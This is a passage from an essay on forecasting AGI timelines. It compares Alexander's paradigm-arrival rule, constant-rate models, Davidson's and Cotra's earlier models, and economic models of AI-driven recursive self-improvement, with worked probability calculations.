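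P(next advance within t years) = t / (t + T)

With T = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. With T = 16, it reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen.

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should give a 25% chance that the paradigm is discovered within three to five years, about as long as believers in LLMs expect AGI to take. This compares his early scenario with their central one. His median is nine to sixteen years, and the same formula gives a 10% chance that the discovery takes more than 81 years if the median is nine, or more than 144 if it is sixteen. He has a good reply to anyone who is sure that AGI is far off, but his numbers don't show that a missing paradigm would cause little delay.

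The formula is well calibrated if it is applied every year from one advance to the next. Between 1967 and 2010, it would have given a 25% chance each year to an advance within the next T/3 years, where T is the time since the last advance, and this would have come true in the last quarter of those 43 years. The same is true of a gap of any length. But people tend to ask about the next paradigm during a boom, which often follows an advance, and at that stage the formula is too optimistic. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance (8/9) of another advance of that size by 2026, but on Alexander's own account none came.

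In 2018, hardly anyone would have picked out the transformer as the most recent great advance. Something published in 2023 may turn out to be another, and the catch-all would then already include a discovered method whose importance nobody has recognised.

### The same list with a constant rate

Alexander's formula uses only the date of the latest advance. A forecaster can use more of his list by assuming a constant *arrival rate*, r, the chance per year that somebody makes a discovery of this kind. If the rate is fairly low, then

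P(next advance within t years) = 1 − e^(−rt)

The chance reaches 25% when t = 0.288/r, and 50% when t = 0.693/r.

The list has three advances in the sixteen years since deep learning in 2010, so r is 3/16. If the count starts in 1967 and includes only deep learning and the transformer, there are two advances in 59 years, so r is 2/59.

| Rule | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
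| Alexander's, since the transformer (T = 9) | 3 years | 9 years |
| Alexander's, since deep learning (T = 16) | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Constant rate, three advances in 16 years | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Constant rate, two advances in 59 years | 8.5 years | 20 years |

The 25% point varies by a factor of more than five, even though every row uses the same history. The difference comes from the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the rate. A forecaster who counts chatbots and reasoning models as paradigms will expect another paradigm soon, but it may be no bigger than those were. If the forecaster counts only advances as big as deep learning, there are just one or two examples from which to estimate a rate.

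The list is also open to dispute because it leaves out backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers, which became popular in 1986. Adding it to the last row gives three advances in 59 years and lowers the 25% point from 8.5 years to 5.7.

Even with an agreed list of advances, a rate estimated from only a few is very uncertain. If three advances arrived at random in sixteen years, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.6 to 8.8 advances per sixteen years. The time by which the next advance has a 25% chance of arriving could then be anywhere from six months to seven years. For two advances in 59 years, the same calculation gives a range of just over two years to seventy years.

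A more basic difficulty is that a paradigm as important as the LLM might still not produce AGI. If the sceptics are right, none of the six advances on the list has done so. We have no record from which to estimate the chance that a new advance would be enough, but suppose it is one in three. Sufficient advances would then occur at a third of the rate of all advances, which moves the 25% point from 1.5 years to 4.6 in the third row and from 8.5 years to 25 in the last.

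I think Alexander's argument rebuts confident claims that a missing paradigm puts AGI decades away, since nothing in this history would justify that confidence. It gives much weaker support to any particular figure, because the figure depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

### Two older models

Tom Davidson used a similar approach in 2021, when he worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, but he estimated the arrival of AGI itself. In the simplest version of his model of "semi-informative priors", each year of AI research is a trial that might succeed. After n failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is

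1 / (n + N)

where 1/N is the chance he would have given to the very first year. Over the next m years, the chance of success comes to

m / (m + n + N − 1)

Davidson counted each year without AGI as a failure, starting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. That made 64 failures by 2020. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(16 + 64 + 299), or about 4%. He got other figures when he measured trials by the number of researchers or the amount of computing instead of by years. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

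If N is 1, Davidson's formula becomes m/(m + n), which is Alexander's with different letters. A high N expresses scepticism before the first trial, which Alexander's rule leaves out. Leaving it out makes sense for paradigms, which have arrived before, but not for AGI, which has not. Davidson chose N by looking at other reference classes, such as how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. He deliberately left out any judgement of how close AI seemed to be. In his simplest version, every year without AGI counts equally as a failure, even one in which AI learned to hold a conversation.

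Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had published a model in 2020 based on computing power. She estimated how much computing developers would need to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and when they could afford it, given falling prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her estimates of the requirement came from biology and ranged from roughly 10²⁴ operations, the computing a human brain does while growing up, to roughly 10⁴¹, the computing done by all animals' nervous systems during evolution. She weighted these and several estimates in between to reach a median date of about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

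Her highest figure is 56 doublings above her lowest. If the computing that developers can effectively buy doubles every year, each thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the predicted date by ten years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that the model assumes the wrong method. How much computing a system needs depends on how it works, and he expected AGI to come from methods that nobody knew in 2020. The brain's requirements would then be a poor guide to how much computing AGI needs. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose similar calculation in 1988 gave a date of about 2010.

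Success by some method is at least as probable as success by method A, which answers part of the objection. If the methods of 2020 would reach the goal by 2050, an unknown method could only bring the date forward, so Cotra's date would be a kind of upper limit. But that limit depends on her estimate for the known methods, for which she had no direct evidence. GPT-4 did not become AGI, although its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times a common estimate of what a human brain performs through childhood and youth. Byrnes thinks the right method would need only a fraction of that estimate.

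Forecasters now mostly rely on measured trends. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate programming, then models how much that would speed up research. This approach uses data instead of guesses about the brain, but it accounts for undiscovered methods only to the extent that past discoveries shaped the trend.

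### Combining known and unknown methods

A complete timeline has to cover both the possibility that current methods are enough and the possibility that they are not. In its simplest form,

P(AGI within t years) = p × C(t) + (1 − p) × N(t − d)

Here p is the probability that current methods suffice, and C(t) is the chance that they produce a working system within t years if they do suffice. N(t − d) is the chance that somebody discovers a sufficient new method within t − d years, where d is the delay between the discovery and a working system. The sum is slightly too low, because a new method might produce a working system first even if current methods would eventually have done so.

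Take a forecaster who thinks p is 50%, C(10) is 80% and the delay is three years. She uses Alexander's rule with T = 9 and assumes that the next advance will be enough. Somebody then has to make the discovery within seven years, which has a chance of 7/16, or 44%. Her probability of AGI within ten years is

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.44) = 0.62

or 62%. The table keeps the 80% and the three years, but varies p and the rule for new methods.

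| Rule for new methods | If p = 20% | If p = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, three advances in 16 years | 74% | 78% |
| Alexander's, T = 9 | 51% | 67% |
| Alexander's, T = 16 | 40% | 63% |
| Constant rate, two advances in 59 years | 33% | 59% |

The answer varies little from row to row for a forecaster who trusts current methods, but it ranges from a third to three quarters for one who doubts them. Sceptics therefore have the most reason to care how often new paradigms arrive, and those who refuse to estimate this have no basis for saying AGI is unlikely within ten years.

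The delay between discovering a method and seeing its results also matters. With T = 9 and ten years to go, a new method has a 53% chance of arriving in time if there is no delay and a 36% chance if the delay is five years. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and he expects companies to exploit the next idea quickly because they now have enormous data centres. He is probably right if the new method runs well on the same chips, but one that needed different hardware could take much longer.

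People also need time to put AI to use. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander suggests ten years as a naive median for how long AI will take to spread through most jobs, compared with about twenty for the personal computer. That delay matters for forecasts of employment, but not for forecasts of when a dangerous system could exist in a laboratory. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear before its developers have deployed it.

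### The figures people give

Estimates of the chance that current methods will suffice differ widely. One researcher who replied to Byrnes gave a 65% chance that, if AGI or the full automation of AI research arrives before 2035, LLMs will basically have scaled to it. He could imagine changing this to anything between 30% and 90%. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), gave about a 20% chance that LLMs will become a transformative technology or more.

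These figures are less far apart than they look. The 65% assumes that AGI arrives early, and the early arrivals are the ones in which current methods are most likely to have worked. It can't simply replace p in the formula. Another figure from the replies to Byrnes helps to convert it, a chance of about 20% that AGI arrives within a decade even if the current wave of progress fizzles out. Suppose "fizzles" means that LLMs do not get there by 2035. Let x be the probability of AGI by then. Current methods account for 0.65x and new ones for 0.35x, so

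0.35x = 0.2 × (1 − 0.65x)

which gives x ≈ 42%. Current methods contribute about 27 percentage points of this and new ones about 15. The person who gave the 65% might not accept the result, since the two figures come from different exchanges and "fizzles" is vague. Still, a 65% that sounds like strong faith in LLMs is compatible with a 27% chance that they reach AGI by 2035.

The same evidence often supports both sides. Several other designs now perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. One person who replied to Byrnes took this as a sign that most progress comes from scale, which favours current methods. Another answered that all the designs may share a limitation.

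Time should settle some of this. A third person in the discussion expected growth in computing to slow by about 2030 to 2032, as developers also run short of new text, and said that if LLMs have not automated AI research by then, a new paradigm is probably necessary. Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 50%. She gives current methods an 80% chance of reaching AGI by 2032 if they are sufficient, and gives a new method a 10% chance by then if they are not. If 2032 passes without AGI, p falls to

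(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

From then on, her timeline would depend mainly on the rate at which new paradigms arrive, which is the part she knows least about.

Toby Ord argued in 2026 that everyone should hold broad timelines because informed people disagree so much. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, with a long tail after it. Someone who thought current methods would either succeed soon or not at all, leaving AI to wait for a new method, could have a forecast of this shape, though Kokotajlo may have other reasons for his.

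With T = 12, Alexander's rule would give an interval of 1.3 to 108 years, which is close to Ord's. The two differ more about the near future. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, while the rule gives 29% for a new paradigm alone, before any delay. Their agreement about the long run doesn't confirm either, because any forecaster who is very unsure of the scale of the answer will produce a similar range.

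Ord also rejects the idea that such uncertainty lets people believe whichever date they like. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### When AI does the research

A constant arrival rate requires the search for new methods to keep the same effective pace. Alexander thinks ideas get harder to find but fields attract more researchers as they grow, so the two effects roughly cancel. He expects AI researchers to speed up the search.

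The slowest row in the first table, two advances in 59 years, shows how much this matters. If the rate doubles every two years from now on, the 25% point moves from 8.5 years to 4, and the median from 20 years to 6. If the rate halves every ten years because ideas run out, the 25% point moves to about 13 years, and there is no median because the advance has only a 39% chance of ever coming.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine when AI's help with research would make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It feeds back into further improvement in two ways:

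1. Past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find. In most industries they make them harder.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find the next improvement.

The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of the second loop's two links to get that loop's strength, then add the strength of the first loop. If the total is more than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is less than 1, growth slows unless the outside inputs keep rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the first loop has a strength of 0.6. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.6%, the second loop adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, so even with AI's help, growth slows unless the outside inputs keep rising.

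Cunningham and colleagues estimate from limited data that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. They call the calculation tentative, partly because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Shortages of human judgement, data or computing for experiments could weaken the feedback loop before it reaches the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

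A forecaster can't tell from the speed of progress whether AI research is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that self-amplification can start before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without it. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is therefore compatible with a feedback loop still too weak to sustain itself.

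These models also measure improvements by their effect on efficiency or capability, so many small efficiency gains can count as much as a new paradigm. AI may be much better at finding small gains than new paradigms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI becomes very good at some kinds of optimisation without helping with every type of algorithmic improvement. Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way that better software tools do. If he is right, new paradigms could keep arriving at roughly the same rate while everything else in AI research speeds up.

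The rate may also depend on how well current methods are doing. Alexander says that leading laboratories won't take risks on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, then progress at the old pace. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks for AI, has claimed that enthusiasm for LLMs set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years because it drew attention away from other ideas. If either is right, a count of paradigms found during the LLM boom would underestimate how many researchers could find once they needed one.

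### What laboratory staff can add

Alexander's prediction of a quick recovery depends on laboratories already having proposals, and only their staff can check whether these exist and how good they are. In June 2024, OpenAI employees working on o1 knew about a method that outsiders could not include in their trend lines, so they could have forecast the next year's scores better than anyone else.

Inside knowledge covers unpublished methods but not undiscovered ones. An employee who knows of three unpublished methods can take them out of the catch-all category and judge them by their first experimental results. She has to reason from past rates about whatever remains, just as an outsider does.

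She may still know more about some of the other terms in the formula. Results from unreleased models could help her judge whether current methods are running out, and plans for data centres could help her estimate the delay. Cunningham and colleagues list facts that companies could safely publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These would help outsiders judge whether the pace of research is changing, although routine improvements might be a poor guide to new paradigms.

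In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. He was claiming that no undiscovered method was needed. The company's unpublished results could be good evidence for that claim, though he also needed to persuade investors. If an employee says instead that a breakthrough is still missing but will come within three years, her access to the laboratory lends much less support to her prediction, unless she has already seen the idea she expects to work.
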